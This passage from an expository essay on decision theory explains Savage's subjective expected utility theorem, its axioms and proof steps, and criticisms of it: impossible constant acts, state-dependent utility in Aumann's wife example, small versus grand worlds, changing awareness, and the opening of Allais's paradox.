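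We could rule out such rankings with further axioms. Conder and Slinko, in *A Counterexample to Fishburn's Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability*, describe the infinite list of "cancellation" conditions that Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg supplied, which together with de Finetti's condition are necessary and sufficient for a matching probability to exist. Each condition forbids a pattern like the bettor's, in which each state appears equally often on both sides of a set of comparisons. It is hard to see why a condition on a long list of comparisons should appeal to anyone who does not already think in terms of probabilities. Fishburn describes a general dilemma. Axioms simple enough to be persuasive work only with strong assumptions about the structure of the problem, and without those assumptions the axioms are complicated.

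### Dividing the world until numbers appear

Savage chose a structural assumption, P6. Applied to bets, it implies that if $A$ is more probable than $B$, the person can divide the world into finitely many events, each so improbable that adding any one of them to $B$ still leaves $A$ more probable. De Finetti had assumed more directly that a person can divide the world into any number of equally probable events, which is true of someone convinced that a certain coin is fair. Savage thought this might look ad hoc, and that such a coin was a considerable idealisation. He found P6 easier to accept, even though it is logically stronger.

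Abdellaoui and Wakker compare the next step to measuring with a rod. The rod is a small event that is not null. We find a second event, outside the first, that is equally probable, then a third outside both, and continue until what remains of the world is less probable than the rod. The process must stop, because there cannot be infinitely many non-overlapping events of the same positive probability. We can then measure any other event by the number of rods it contains, and smaller rods give a more exact result.

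A fair coin makes this practical. Suppose we want to know Ann's probability of rain tomorrow. Three tosses have eight possible sequences, and we first check that she doesn't mind which sequence she stakes a prize on. She would rather stake the prize on rain than on a list of five sequences, but she prefers a list of six to rain. Each sequence has a probability of 1/8, so her probability of rain lies between 5/8 (0.625) and 6/8 (0.75). Further tosses narrow the interval. If her probability is 0.7, she will answer as follows.

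| Tosses | Possible sequences | Rain ranks between lists of | Interval for the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 5 and 6 sequences | 0.625 to 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 11 and 12 sequences | 0.6875 to 0.75 |
| 6 | 64 | 44 and 45 sequences | 0.6875 to 0.7031 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 716 and 717 sequences | 0.6992 to 0.7002 |

After ten tosses, the interval is 1/1024 wide. This takes only ten questions about rain, because each toss halves the interval and one comparison shows which half to keep. Each time, Ann only has to say which of two bets she prefers, without stating a probability or even knowing what one is.

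In general, for a division of the world into $n$ equally probable events, let $k(B,n)$ be the largest number of them that, taken together, are no more probable than $B$. The probability of $B$ is then

$$P(B) = \lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{k(B,n)}{n}.$$

Neth compares this to estimating the area of a figure by drawing it on squared paper and counting the squares it covers, then repeating with smaller squares. This also shows why probabilities add. If one event contains between $k$ and $k+1$ of the small events, and a second, non-overlapping event contains between $l$ and $l+1$, then together they contain between $k+l$ and $k+l+2$. The possible error of two small events becomes negligible as $n$ grows.

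P6 rules out the five-horse ranking. If the bettor also ranked events involving long series of coin tosses, and satisfied all the axioms, we could measure each horse's chance of winning as a number of toss sequences. These numbers add up like any others, so his four comparisons could not all hold.

The method also shows why there is only one probability. Any probability that matches Ann's ranking must give 1/1024 to each sequence of ten tosses, and so must place rain in the same narrow interval. Wakker, in *Misunderstandings about Savage (1954)*, shows that assuming only that each event contains a smaller one would not be enough. Suppose a machine will produce a number between 0 and 1. With probability 2/3 the number is one half, and otherwise it is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range. Let the events be finite collections of intervals, each including its right end but not its left.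 We can always make an event less probable by shortening an interval, even one that contains one half. But in any finite division of the range, the piece that contains one half has a probability above 2/3, which violates P6. If we change the 2/3 to 3/4, the ranking of events stays the same, so two different probabilities fit it.

### From acts to lotteries

So far we have probabilities for events, but we can use them only to compare bets with two prizes. We next need to show that a person is indifferent between any two acts that give the same consequences with the same probabilities. Denti (2015), in *Subjective Expected Utility*, calls the proof very tedious, but the idea is simple. Here are two acts that depend on two tosses of a fair coin, with an intermediate act.

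| Act | Heads, heads | Heads, tails | Tails, heads | Tails, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First act | $100 | $50 | $0 | $0 |
| Intermediate act | $0 | $50 | $0 | $100 |
| Second act | $50 | $0 | $0 | $100 |

The first act and the intermediate one differ only in whether the 100 dollars comes with two heads or two tails. P2 lets us replace the results they share with a payoff of zero, which leaves a choice between staking 100 dollars on two heads and staking it on two tails. These events are equally probable, so the person is indifferent. Likewise, the intermediate act and the second act differ only in whether 50 dollars comes with "heads, tails" or "heads, heads". P4 ensures that events equally probable when 100 dollars is at stake are also equally probable when 50 dollars is, so the person is again indifferent. By transitivity, the person is indifferent between the first act and the second.

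Exchanges like these can turn any act with finitely many consequences into any other that gives those consequences the same probabilities. We may first have to cut some events into pieces of matching size, which is possible because Savage's probability lets us divide every event in any proportion. It also means that for every lottery over finitely many consequences, there is an act that produces it. A person's preferences among acts therefore determine their preferences among lotteries. In the theory, nothing else about an act affects how the person ranks it, including whether its results depend on a coin, a horse or the weather.

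### How P2 yields utility

Savage can now use von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which derives utilities from preferences among lotteries. The theorem's completeness and transitivity conditions follow from P1, its independence condition mainly from P2, and its continuity condition from P6.

Take three lotteries $Q$, $R$ and $T$, and an event $E$ with probability $\alpha$. Let $f$ be an act that, if $E$ happens, gives the consequences of $Q$ with $Q$'s probabilities, and let $g$ do the same for $R$. Let $h$ do the same for $T$ if $E$ does not happen. Then $f_E h$ gives a chance $\alpha$ of playing $Q$ and otherwise $T$, while $g_E h$ gives a chance $\alpha$ of playing $R$ and otherwise $T$. The two acts agree outside $E$, so by P2 the person's preference between them does not depend on $h$, and therefore does not depend on $T$.

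We still have to show that the person's preference between these mixtures is the same as their preference between $Q$ and $R$. First let $\alpha$ be one half. Suppose the person prefers $Q$ to $R$, but finds an even chance of $R$ or $T$ at least as good as an even chance of $Q$ or $T$. Since it makes no difference which lottery $T$ is, we can replace it with $Q$, so an even chance of $R$ or $Q$ is at least as good as $Q$. Replacing $T$ with $R$ instead shows that $R$ is at least as good as an even chance of $Q$ or $R$. By transitivity, $R$ is at least as good as $Q$, which contradicts the original preference. A similar argument, which changes one of $n$ equally probable events at a time, covers other fractions, and Savage's fine divisions of the world extend the result to the remaining values of $\alpha$.

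Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem then provides the utilities. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) gives a proof of the theorem that a computer can check. The proof first establishes that a greater chance of the better of two lotteries is always an improvement, that indifference carries over to mixtures, and that some mixture of a better and a worse lottery is exactly as good as any given lottery ranked between them.

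Abdellaoui and Wakker show that Savage could have measured utility with events instead of lotteries. The traveller in the earlier example likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. She might be indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and an act that sends her to Amsterdam if two tosses of a fair coin both land tails, and to Cardiff otherwise. That act gives her a 3/4 probability of going to Cardiff, so if Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1, Bangkok would have a utility of 3/4.

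Suppose an act sends her to Cardiff with probability 0.2, to Bangkok with probability 0.4 and to Amsterdam with probability 0.4. We can divide the event that leads to Bangkok into two parts, one three times as probable as the other, and send her to Cardiff on the larger part and to Amsterdam on the smaller. Abdellaoui and Wakker prove that she is indifferent to this change, because P2 lets us ignore what happens outside the event and the same exchange rate of three quarters applies within every event. Her chance of Cardiff is now 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, and otherwise she goes to Amsterdam. In the same way, an act that offers Bangkok with probability 0.6 and Amsterdam with probability 0.4 becomes a 0.45 chance of Cardiff. Both acts now offer only the best and worst destinations, so she must prefer the first, which gives her a greater chance of the best.

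The figures 0.5 and 0.45 are also the expected utilities of the two acts. If the worst consequence has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, an act's expected utility is the chance of the best consequence in a gamble between the two that is as good as the act. This partly explains why anyone should care about an average of utilities, even in a choice they will make only once. The average represents a single chance of getting the best consequence, not what would happen over many repetitions.

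The proof has now used P2 to add events to a comparison, to exchange prizes between equally probable events, and to derive independence. Someone who rejects P2 can keep the first step by adopting Neth's weaker conditions, but has no general reason to accept the other two.

### Infinitely many consequences and the limit on utility

The argument so far covers acts with finitely many possible consequences. P7 extends it to all other acts by bounding each one between two simpler acts. Suppose all utilities lie between 0 and 1, and divide that range into a hundred equal bands. Group together the states in which an act's utility falls in the same band. We get the first simpler act by replacing the original's consequences in each group with a gamble worth exactly the bottom of the band, and the second by using gambles worth exactly the top. By P7, the original act is at least as good as the first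 and no better than the second. The expected utilities of these two acts differ by 0.01. As the bands narrow, the only value left for the original act is its expected utility.

This assumes that utility has an upper and a lower limit. Savage did not realise in 1954 that his axioms guarantee it. Fishburn published a proof in 1970. The argument uses a version of the St Petersburg game, in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads. If utility had no upper limit, there would be an act $f$ that gave a prize with a utility of at least 2 if the first head came on toss 1, a better prize with a utility of at least 4 if it came on toss 2, a still better one with a utility of at least 8 if it came on toss 3, and so on. Each possibility adds at least 1 to the expected utility, since the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. For any given consequence, we can therefore cut $f$ off after enough tosses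 to get a simpler act that is better than that consequence but no better than $f$. So the person must prefer $f$ to every consequence.

Now let $g$ be the same act as $f$, except that a head on toss 1 also wins the second prize. The person must prefer $g$ to $f$, because $g$ is better on an event with probability 1/2 and the same elsewhere. But $f$ is better than every consequence $g$ might yield, so by P7 $f$ must be at least as good as $g$. This is a contradiction, so utility must have an upper limit. A similar argument with worse and worse consequences shows that it must also have a lower limit.

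The limit excludes some natural ways of valuing things. If there is no greatest possible fortune, a person's utility cannot equal their wealth in dollars, or even its logarithm. If there is no greatest possible number of lives saved, a person cannot value each additional life as much as the last. Someone who finds this unacceptable has to reject an axiom or restrict the acts that the axioms cover. Patrick Suppes restricted the acts in 1956, with a theory that ranks acts by expected utility only when each act's own utilities stay within some limits. As Fishburn points out, Suppes's theory puts no limit on utility as a whole. Savage's theory brings in the troublesome act by requiring a person to rank every function from states to consequences.

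### The theorem

We can now state the result in full. A person's preferences among all acts satisfy P1 to P7 if and only if there are

- a finitely additive probability $P$ on the events, which divides every event in any proportion, and
- a utility function $u$ on the consequences, which has upper and lower limits and is not constant,

such that for all acts $f$ and $g$,

$$f \succsim g \quad \text{if and only if} \quad \int_S u(f(s))\,dP(s) \ge \int_S u(g(s))\,dP(s).$$

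The integral over the set of states $S$ extends the sum that defines expected utility to infinitely many states. "Finitely additive" means that the probability of a union of finitely many non-overlapping events equals the sum of their probabilities, though this need not hold for infinitely many. Savage knew of no argument for requiring more. Adding another axiom gives countable additivity, which extends the rule to infinite sequences of non-overlapping events. The axiom applies to any sequence of ever smaller events that have no state common to all of them. It requires that if an act is better than getting a bad consequence for sure, then for some event in the sequence, the act is also better than one that gives a good prize if that event occurs and the bad consequence otherwise.

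In the theorem, the probability $P$ is unique, and the utility function is unique except for its scale and zero point. Utility functions $u$ and $v$ therefore represent the same preferences exactly when $v = au + b$ for some numbers $a > 0$ and $b$. Both uniqueness results assume that a consequence has the same utility in every state, and critics doubt that preferences alone can justify this assumption.

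### What "as if" means

A person whose preferences satisfy the axioms chooses *as if* they were maximising the expected value of $u$ under $P$. As Pawitan and Lee point out, the person need not be aware of either function. The theorem also does not establish that the person is really maximising expected utility. If utility is scaled from 0 to 1, ranking acts by the square of expected utility gives the same order as ranking them by expected utility, since squaring non-negative numbers does not change their order. The probability is unique only among expected utility representations.

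Neth distinguishes two views of what the probabilities are. For a constructivist, they are a way of describing preferences, and for Ann to have a probability of 0.7 for rain is just for her to prefer certain bets to others. For a realist, Ann's degree of confidence is separate from her preferences, and her bets measure it. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek imagined a Zen monk who is indifferent to everything that could happen but still has opinions about what will. A constructivist must conclude that the monk has no probabilities. A realist can say that he has them but that no bet will reveal them. The realist's answer is more believable, but it weakens the connection between the theorem and a person's actual beliefs. Suppose a man is confident that it will rain but always bets as if it won't. His preferences may satisfy every axiom, and the theorem will then assign him a low probability of rain.

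The theorem alone also does not show that anyone *ought* to maximise expected utility. It applies only to people whose preferences satisfy the axioms, and they already prefer the acts with the highest expected utility, so they learn nothing new from the advice to choose them. The theorem does not help people who violate the axioms either, because it gives them no probabilities to calculate with. To derive an "ought", we have to add that reason requires people to obey the axioms. This is plausible for some of them, but hardly for a structural assumption such as P6. One reader made this objection in the discussion of the forum post *A summary of Savage's foundations for probability*, remarking how bizarre it would be to say that the world ought to satisfy P6.

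A defender of Savage can reply that P6 is harmless because anyone can add a coin to their picture of the world. If every way of extending a person's preferences to bets involving the coin would violate P1 to P4, as it would for the five-horse bettor, then something is wrong with the preferences they already have. This reply has some force, but the argument then depends on whether people ought to have consistent preferences about acts they will never face. Neth takes a more modest view of what such a theorem can do for someone who is partly irrational. An adviser can measure Ann's probabilities from her choices among simple bets, then use them to advise her on complicated choices she finds difficult. The adviser still needs a separate reason to recommend expected utility over some other rule.

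Nobody can confirm by observation that someone satisfies the axioms, either, because the axioms cover all acts and a person makes only finitely many choices. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a test, published by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito in 2015, that uses finite data. The data are the payments a person bought for each possible state and the prices of those payments. Echenique and Saito found a condition that the data satisfy exactly when the purchases would maximise expected utility for some probability that gives every state a positive value, and for some utility function under which extra money never becomes more valuable as a person gets richer. A computer can check the condition by linear programming. Passing the test shows that the theory fits those purchases, but not whether it would fit the next one.

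### Theories without infinitely many states

Savage's theorem does not apply directly to problems with finitely many states, which is the form in which people usually describe their decisions. Other theories do apply, but Fishburn observes that those with equally strong uniqueness results make other restrictive structural assumptions.

Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann published the most widely used alternative in 1963. They distinguish a horse race, whose probabilities are a matter of opinion, from a roulette wheel, whose probabilities everyone knows. An act assigns a roulette lottery, rather than a definite consequence, to each horse that might win. If someone is indifferent between a ticket that pays 100 dollars if horse A wins and a spin of the wheel that pays 100 dollars with probability 0.3, their probability for horse A is 0.3. Measuring it requires no other states. Anscombe and Aumann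 assume that preferences among lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and that replacing one horse's lottery with a better one never makes an act worse. They also assume that it doesn't matter whether the wheel spins before or after the race.

The proof is much shorter than Savage's because the wheel supplies the numbers that Savage had to construct. Critics object that this assumes some probabilities, when the aim was to derive them from preferences. One answer is to treat the wheel as part of the world, so that a state specifies both the winning horse and the position of the wheel. Savage's axioms can then apply to the enlarged set of states, and the probabilities of the horses follow from his theorem. Savage hinted at this approach. It makes the two theories look less like rivals, since both measure uncertain events against a device with many equally probable results,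 though Savage derives the device's probabilities and the other theory assumes them.

Gul (1992), in *Savage's theorem with a finite number of states*, does not use the wheel. His main assumptions are continuity and a condition similar to independence. The prizes have to provide the fine gradations that Savage got from events, and sums of money can do this.

Abdellaoui and Wakker's theorem of 2020 is the closest to Savage's, and includes his result for acts with finitely many consequences as a special case. They keep P1 to P5 and replace P6 with the two weaker assumptions described earlier. Someone who maximises expected utility could violate only one of these, the assumption that a person can always improve an act on just enough of an event to reach exact indifference. The probabilities need not be countably additive or take every value between 0 and 1. For example, the theorem covers a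 case in which every event's probability is a rational number, so no event has a probability of exactly $1/\sqrt{2}$. Savage's theorem excludes this case because it requires events of every probability.

A die shows why their theorem covers finite sets of states only when the consequences have just two levels of value. Suppose there are three prizes, and every face except the six gives the worst one. Getting the middle prize on a six is then better than getting the worst prize on a six, but worse than getting the best. To make a person indifferent between the middle prize on a six and a bet using only the best and worst prizes, we would have to give the best prize on only part of the six, which is impossible because a single face can't be divided.

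## Constant acts, state-dependent values and small worlds

Critics dispute three assumptions of Savage's theorem: that people have preferences about acts nobody could perform, that a consequence has the same value in every state, and that the states describe the world in enough detail. The axioms bring in the first two only indirectly and leave the third to whoever applies them.

### Acts that nobody could perform

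Savage's theory requires people to rank many constant acts that are impossible, such as one that produces a good six-egg omelette even when one of the eggs is rotten. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an act that leads to a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. Another such act would guarantee a sunny picnic even in the rain.

The theory cannot simply drop constant acts, because P3, P4, P5 and P7 all rely on them to rank consequences. Pawitan and Lee suggest thinking of a constant act as a gift rather than a bet. This works for money, which a person can receive in any weather, but not for a sunny picnic, which is impossible in the rain.

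A defender might reply that a preference is a judgement about which option is better, so the options need not be possible. The walker can judge that a sunny picnic is better than a wet stroll. But she must also compare a guaranteed sunny picnic with an ordinary act, such as a bet that pays 100 dollars if it rains, and to do so she has to imagine a rainy day on which her picnic is sunny. The reply also fits poorly with Savage's aim of making preferences observable in choices, since nobody can choose an impossible option.

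In 2018, Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu proved that two constant acts are enough, as long as the person prefers one to the other and each act has only finitely many consequences. Suppose the two constant acts pay 100 dollars and nothing, with utilities of 1 and 0, and the walker's bets show that her probability of dry weather is 0.6. She is indifferent between two acts:

- a sunny picnic if it is dry, and nothing if it rains
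- 100 dollars if it is dry and two tosses of a fair coin do not both land heads, and nothing otherwise.

The second act gives her 100 dollars with probability 0.6 × 3/4 = 0.45. If $u$ is the utility of the picnic, then $0.6u = 0.45$, so $u$ is 0.75, and finding it didn't require her to consider a sunny picnic in the rain.

This repair has little practical downside, since real choices rarely involve infinitely many consequences. It also removes the argument that utility must have an upper limit, because that argument relied on an act with infinitely many prizes. But it still assumes that 100 dollars is worth as much to her in the rain as in dry weather.

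### A bet on a wife's survival

Robert Aumann, a mathematician and game theorist, challenged this kind of assumption in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). He described a man who loves his wife and thinks she has an even chance of surviving a dangerous operation she needs. If the man can stake a prize of 100 dollars on either her survival or a fair coin landing heads, he may well choose her survival, because money would mean less to him without her. Savage's definition then implies that he thinks her survival more probable than heads, when in fact he thinks they are equally probable.

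In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) calls the man Mr Smith and distinguishes four ways he might react to her death. In each case, $x$ dollars has utility $x$ if she survives.

| Mr Smith's reaction | Utility of $x$ dollars if she dies | His credence that she will survive | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | $\sqrt{x}$ | 1/2 | No consistent ranking of events |
| Ascetic | $-x$ | 2/3 | Her death is less probable than an impossible event |
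| Devastated | The same for every $x$ | 1/2 | She is certain to survive |
| Downhearted | $x/2$ | 1/2 | She has a 2/3 chance of surviving |

The cautious husband violates P4. Suppose he can bet either that his wife will die, or that she will survive and a wheel with five equal sections will stop on red. The second event has a probability of 1/10. If the prize is 100 dollars, the bet on her death has an expected utility of 5 and the other bet has 10. If the prize is 9 dollars, the figures are 1.5 and 0.9. He therefore prefers the second bet when the prize is 100 dollars and the first when it is 9 dollars, although his beliefs are the same in both cases.

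The ascetic husband violates P3, because he generally prefers more money to less but not if his wife dies. Baccelli counts this as the husband's only violation, but Hartmann's later proof that P3 is redundant implies that the husband also violates P7.

The other two husbands are more troubling for Savage because they satisfy every axiom. The devastated husband bets just like a man who is certain that his wife will live. An observer who tried to learn an expert's opinion from her bets could be badly misled in the same way. Baccelli imagines a political analyst who expects a candidate to win but would be so appalled by the result that she would not care about any money she won on it.

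### One set of preferences, many probabilities

If utility can depend on the state, the expected utility of an act $f$ is

$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s), s).$$

Each state contributes a probability multiplied by a utility to an act's expected utility, and a person's preferences depend only on these products. We can therefore raise a state's probability and lower the utilities in that state to compensate. Here are two descriptions of the same person, where $u$ is a utility function that does not depend on the state.

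| | First state | Second state |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in description A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Utility in description A | $u$ | $u$ |
| Probability in description B | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Utility in description B | $0.625u$ | $2.5u$ |
| Product in either description | $0.5u$ | $0.5u$ |

Every act has the same expected utility in both descriptions, so no choice could show which one is correct. The same method works for any number of states. We pick a positive number $a(s)$ for each state, multiply the state's probability by it and divide the state's utilities by it, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Karni and Schmeidler (1991) point out in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* that we can also add a different constant to the utilities in each state, because this changes the expected utility of every act by the same amount. Charles-Cadogan (2026) proves a similar result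 in *Local Expected Utility in Infinite Dimensions* for choices among uncertain streams of income or consumption. Even with unlimited data on such choices, we can learn only the products of probability and utility, unless we measure utility separately.

Savage's probability is therefore unique only if we assume that utility does not vary with the state. P3 and P4 do not justify that assumption, because they restrict only preferences, and both descriptions in the table give the same preferences. The axioms guarantee that some description with state-independent utility fits the person's preferences, but not that this description is true.

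Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 that a person's preferences can fit more than one set of probabilities even if we insist that utility is constant across states. In a simplified version of their example, a trader knows that tomorrow a dollar will buy either 100 yen or 200 yen. She is indifferent between receiving a dollar if the rate is 100 and receiving a dollar if it is 200. If we treat a dollar as having the same value in both states, her probability for each rate is 1/2. But 100 yen will be worth a dollar at the first rate and only half a dollar at the second, so she would rather receive 100 yen if the rate is 100 than if it is 200. If we treat a yen as having the same value in both states, her probabilities are 2/3 for a rate of 100 and 1/3 for a rate of 200. Her preferences satisfy Savage's axioms either way, and we cannot tell from them which currency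 to treat as constant.

### Savage's reply and some alternatives

Savage replied to Aumann later in January 1971 by describing the consequences more fully, much as he had done with the example of the bathing suit and the tennis racket. Mr Smith either receives 100 dollars and has his wife, or receives 100 dollars and has lost her, and he can value these two consequences differently without violating any axiom.

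This brings back the problem of constant acts in a worse form. Suppose Mr Smith can win either 50 dollars or nothing. Combining each amount with his wife's survival or death gives four consequences. An act assigns one of these to each of the two states, so there are 16 acts. Only four are possible, because the others have his wife alive in the state where she dies, or dead in the state where she survives. All four constant acts are impossible. Gaifman and Liu's repair does not help, since it needs two consequences that are available in every state. Savage was prepared to accept such acts, and told Aumann he could imagine that the lady dies medically and yet is restored to her husband in good health. It is hard to see how we could infer Mr Smith's beliefs from his preferences about this.

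Baccelli also objects that the reply rules out state-dependent utility by definition. P3 and P4 were supposed to be conditions that a person might violate, but no real choice could violate them if every consequence includes the state it occurs in. Economists who study insurance routinely assume that the value of money depends on a person's health, and they see nothing wrong with such preferences.

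One alternative is to give up separating beliefs from values. Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, developed a version of Savage's theory that lets utility vary with the state. The products in the table are enough to predict behaviour, so an economist who only wants predictions doesn't need to separate the two. Karni and Schmeidler's 1991 paper keeps more of Savage's theory. It requires P4 only within each event of some finite partition. For the cautious husband, the partition would consist of his wife's survival and her death. His bets then reveal how probable he thinks red is if she survives and how probable he thinks it is if she dies, but not how probable he thinks her survival is.

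Karni and Schmeidler then fix the missing probability by a convention that scales the utilities so that a first extra dollar is worth the same in every state. They wanted to preserve Kenneth Arrow's theorem that a risk-averse investor will buy some of a risky asset exactly when its expected return is better than that of cash. Suppose an asset gains 3 dollars if Mrs Smith survives and loses 4 if she dies. It has an expected loss of 50 cents by the downhearted husband's own credences, but he should still buy it because losing a dollar would matter only half as much to him after her death. The convention assigns a probability of 2/3 to her survival and 1/3 to her death, which gives the asset an expected gain of about 67 cents and so predicts his choice correctly. Karni and Schmeidler acknowledge that these probabilities need not represent anyone's beliefs. The probabilities can also change when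 a person becomes richer.

To recover a person's beliefs, we need to measure the value of money to them in each state separately. An earlier theorem by Karni and Schmeidler does this with hypothetical lotteries, and Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane proved a similar result. The lotteries state the chance of each combination of prize and state, so the person's own beliefs don't affect their answers. For example, we might ask the downhearted husband to imagine that his wife has an even chance of surviving, and to compare receiving 50 dollars only if she survives with receiving 100 dollars only if she dies. If he is indifferent, a dollar is worth half as much to him if she dies. We then offer him the same two prizes as real bets, without stating any probability. If he is indifferent again, he must think that survival and death are equally probable. Savage would have inferred a 2/3 chance of survival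 from the second answer alone.

Baccelli defends this method and shows that it also works for the cautious and ascetic husbands. It shows that the devastated husband ignores bets on his wife's death because he does not care about the money, not because he thinks her death impossible, but it cannot show what probability he gives her death. The method also goes beyond observable choice. Both lotteries in the example give Mrs Smith the same chance of surviving, so her husband can at least ask what he would choose if he believed that figure. But the theorem also requires him to rank lotteries that give her different chances, and nobody ever chooses between one set of beliefs and another. Baccelli thinks that any complete solution must use preferences of this kind.

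Jacques Drèze, and later Karni, developed a different approach for people who can influence which state occurs. Drèze's example is an archer who might miss a target on purpose if he has bet on missing. In a theory that allows for such influence, it serves as further evidence of what people believe and value. But the approach gives up act-state independence, and it doesn't help in the case of Mr Smith, who cannot affect the operation.

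How much this matters depends on what we want the probabilities for. Descriptions A and B recommend the same act in every decision. Karni and Schmeidler add that the two descriptions still agree after the person uses Bayes's rule to update both probabilities on new evidence. Someone who already knows their own credences and utilities can maximise expected utility without worrying about uniqueness, even if their utilities vary with the state. The problem is serious for anyone who wants to learn what another person believes, such as a patient consulting a surgeon, and for the claim that a person's degrees of belief are just a pattern in their preferences.

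### Small worlds and grand worlds

Savage used two proverbs to describe how much of the world a decision should take into account. A person who fully obeyed "Look before you leap" would make only one decision in their whole life, which is how to live it. Someone who follows "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" considers one decision at a time, using a simplified model that leaves out most of the future. Savage thought the first proverb was the proper ideal, but that we have to rely on the second in practice.

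Savage called the simplified model a *small world* and the full description a *grand world*. A state in the small world is an event in the grand world, because it leaves many details open. A consequence in the small world is an act in the grand world. In his example, Jones is deciding whether to buy a sedan, a convertible or neither. Jones may treat owning a convertible as a definite consequence, but what owning one is like depends on the weather, repair costs and much else.

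Preferences in a small world can satisfy all the axioms and still imply the wrong probabilities. Suppose a man thinks that two candidates, A and B, are equally likely to win an election, and values money in proportion to its amount. He bets with a friend for shares in a solar power company, and expects a share to be worth 150 dollars if A wins and 50 dollars if B wins. In his small world, the states say who wins and the consequences say how many shares he gets. A bet that pays one share if A wins is worth 75 dollars to him, and a bet that pays one share if B wins is worth 25. If we add some coin tosses to his small world, his preferences satisfy Savage's axioms but imply a probability of 3/4 that A will win.

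Savage found the condition under which the two worlds agree. For any small-world consequences $x$ and $y$, the difference between their expected utilities in the grand world must be the same whichever small-world state is actual:

$$E(x \mid b) - E(y \mid b) = E(x \mid b') - E(y \mid b')$$

for all small-world states $b$ and $b'$ with positive probability. The man's bets fail this condition, because the difference between having a share and not having one is 150 dollars in one state and 50 in the other. He could fix the problem by including share prices in the states and counting dollars as consequences. Savage called a small world that meets the condition a *microcosm*, and one that satisfies the axioms but gives the wrong probabilities a *pseudomicrocosm*. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane pointed out that this is the problem of state-dependent utility again, with the shares playing the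 part of the yen.

Checking preferences within the small world cannot reveal a pseudomicrocosm, because those preferences satisfy every axiom. Savage thought people were unlikely to be misled this way, but he admitted that he could not find a practical test and that this was a reason for caution. The condition for being a real microcosm refers to the grand world, which people use small worlds to avoid thinking about.

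### Policies as acts

A policy for future decisions is an act in a larger world. Suppose a commuter does not know whether there will be a bus strike tomorrow. If the buses are running, she can take one or cycle. If there is a strike, she can cycle or walk. In a world whose states describe only the weather, the policy "take the bus if possible, otherwise walk" is not an act, because its result in the rain depends on whether there is a strike. If the states also specify whether there is a strike, the policy is an act because it has exactly one consequence in each state.

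| Policy | Buses, dry | Buses, rain | Strike, dry | Strike, rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the bus if possible, otherwise walk | Bus ride | Bus ride | Pleasant walk | Wet walk |
| Always cycle | Pleasant ride | Wet ride | Pleasant ride | Wet ride |

We can do the same for every decision a person might ever face. Each state in the larger world must specify which decision problems arise and everything that determines the results of the available acts. A picking strategy, or policy, names one act for every possible decision problem. It therefore assigns a consequence to each state, so a person can evaluate it by its expected utility. The argument assumes that the policy does not influence which problems arise. This assumption fails for someone known to give in to threats, who would probably receive more of them.

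### When a person's concepts change

Even someone willing to plan a whole life can plan only for possibilities they have thought of. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, extends Savage's theory to people whose concepts change. In one example, a planner deciding where on an island to build a nuclear power plant may not think of a tsunami, or may think of one without distinguishing the directions it could come from. People can also overlook consequences or fail to distinguish between them.

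In Dietrich's model, a person's states, consequences and preferences vary with context. These subjective states resemble small-world states, and the objective states behind them resemble grand-world states, but Savage treated both kinds as fixed. A change of context can turn an act into a constant act. In Savage's omelette example, throwing the sixth egg away leads to a five-egg omelette and, in one of the two states, wastes a good egg. A cook who did not distinguish a wasted good egg from a wasted rotten one would see the same consequence in both states.

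Dietrich gives six axioms, which reduce to Savage's when awareness never changes. A person satisfies them exactly when they maximise expected utility in every context and follow three rules as their awareness changes:

- The utilities of consequences that the change does not affect may be rescaled, but the relative sizes of the gaps between them stay the same.
- The probabilities of events that the change does not affect keep the same ratios to one another.
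- Enough events have probabilities that never change, which Dietrich interprets as objective risks.

Suppose the planner gives calm weather a probability of 0.9 and a storm 0.1. He then realises there could be a tsunami, and gives it a probability of 0.02. By the second rule, the other probabilities must become 0.882 and 0.098, which keeps their ratio at nine to one. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø had found a similar rule for people who discover new acts and consequences, and called it "reverse Bayesianism". David Ahn and Haluk Ergin had found a related one for people who divide the same possibilities more or less finely depending on the description. In both theories, only probabilities change. Dietrich shows that utilities may have to change as well, and that no choice of scale can always avoid this.

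The rules do not determine how probable the planner should think a tsunami is. The second rule is also doubtful when a discovery provides evidence about the old possibilities. A planner who realises that he overlooked tsunamis might reasonably suspect that he underestimated storms too, and change the ratio. Dietrich's axioms apply to the acts a person can conceive of in each context, so they also give the planner no way to compare lifelong policies for dealing with dangers he cannot yet describe.

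## Allais, Ellsberg and the evidence on the sure-thing principle

A person can describe a decision in full, give every consequence the same value in every state, and still reject P2, the axiom that a choice between two acts should not depend on states in which they give the same result. The French economist Maurice Allais presented the best-known example to Savage at a conference in Paris in May 1952. The American economist Daniel Ellsberg published another in 1961.

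### Allais's two choices

A lottery has 100 numbered tickets, one of which will win. You choose between Gamble 1 and Gamble 2, and then separately between Gamble 3 and Gamble 4.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

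Many people choose Gamble 1 because they don't want to risk a certain million. Many of the same people choose Gamble 4, because both gambles will probably pay nothing, and a 10 per cent chance of 5 million looks better than an 11 per cent chance of 1 million.

No utility function fits both choices. Let $u(\$0) = 0$ and $u(\$5\text{ million}) = 1$, and write $v$ for the utility of 1 million. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 requires

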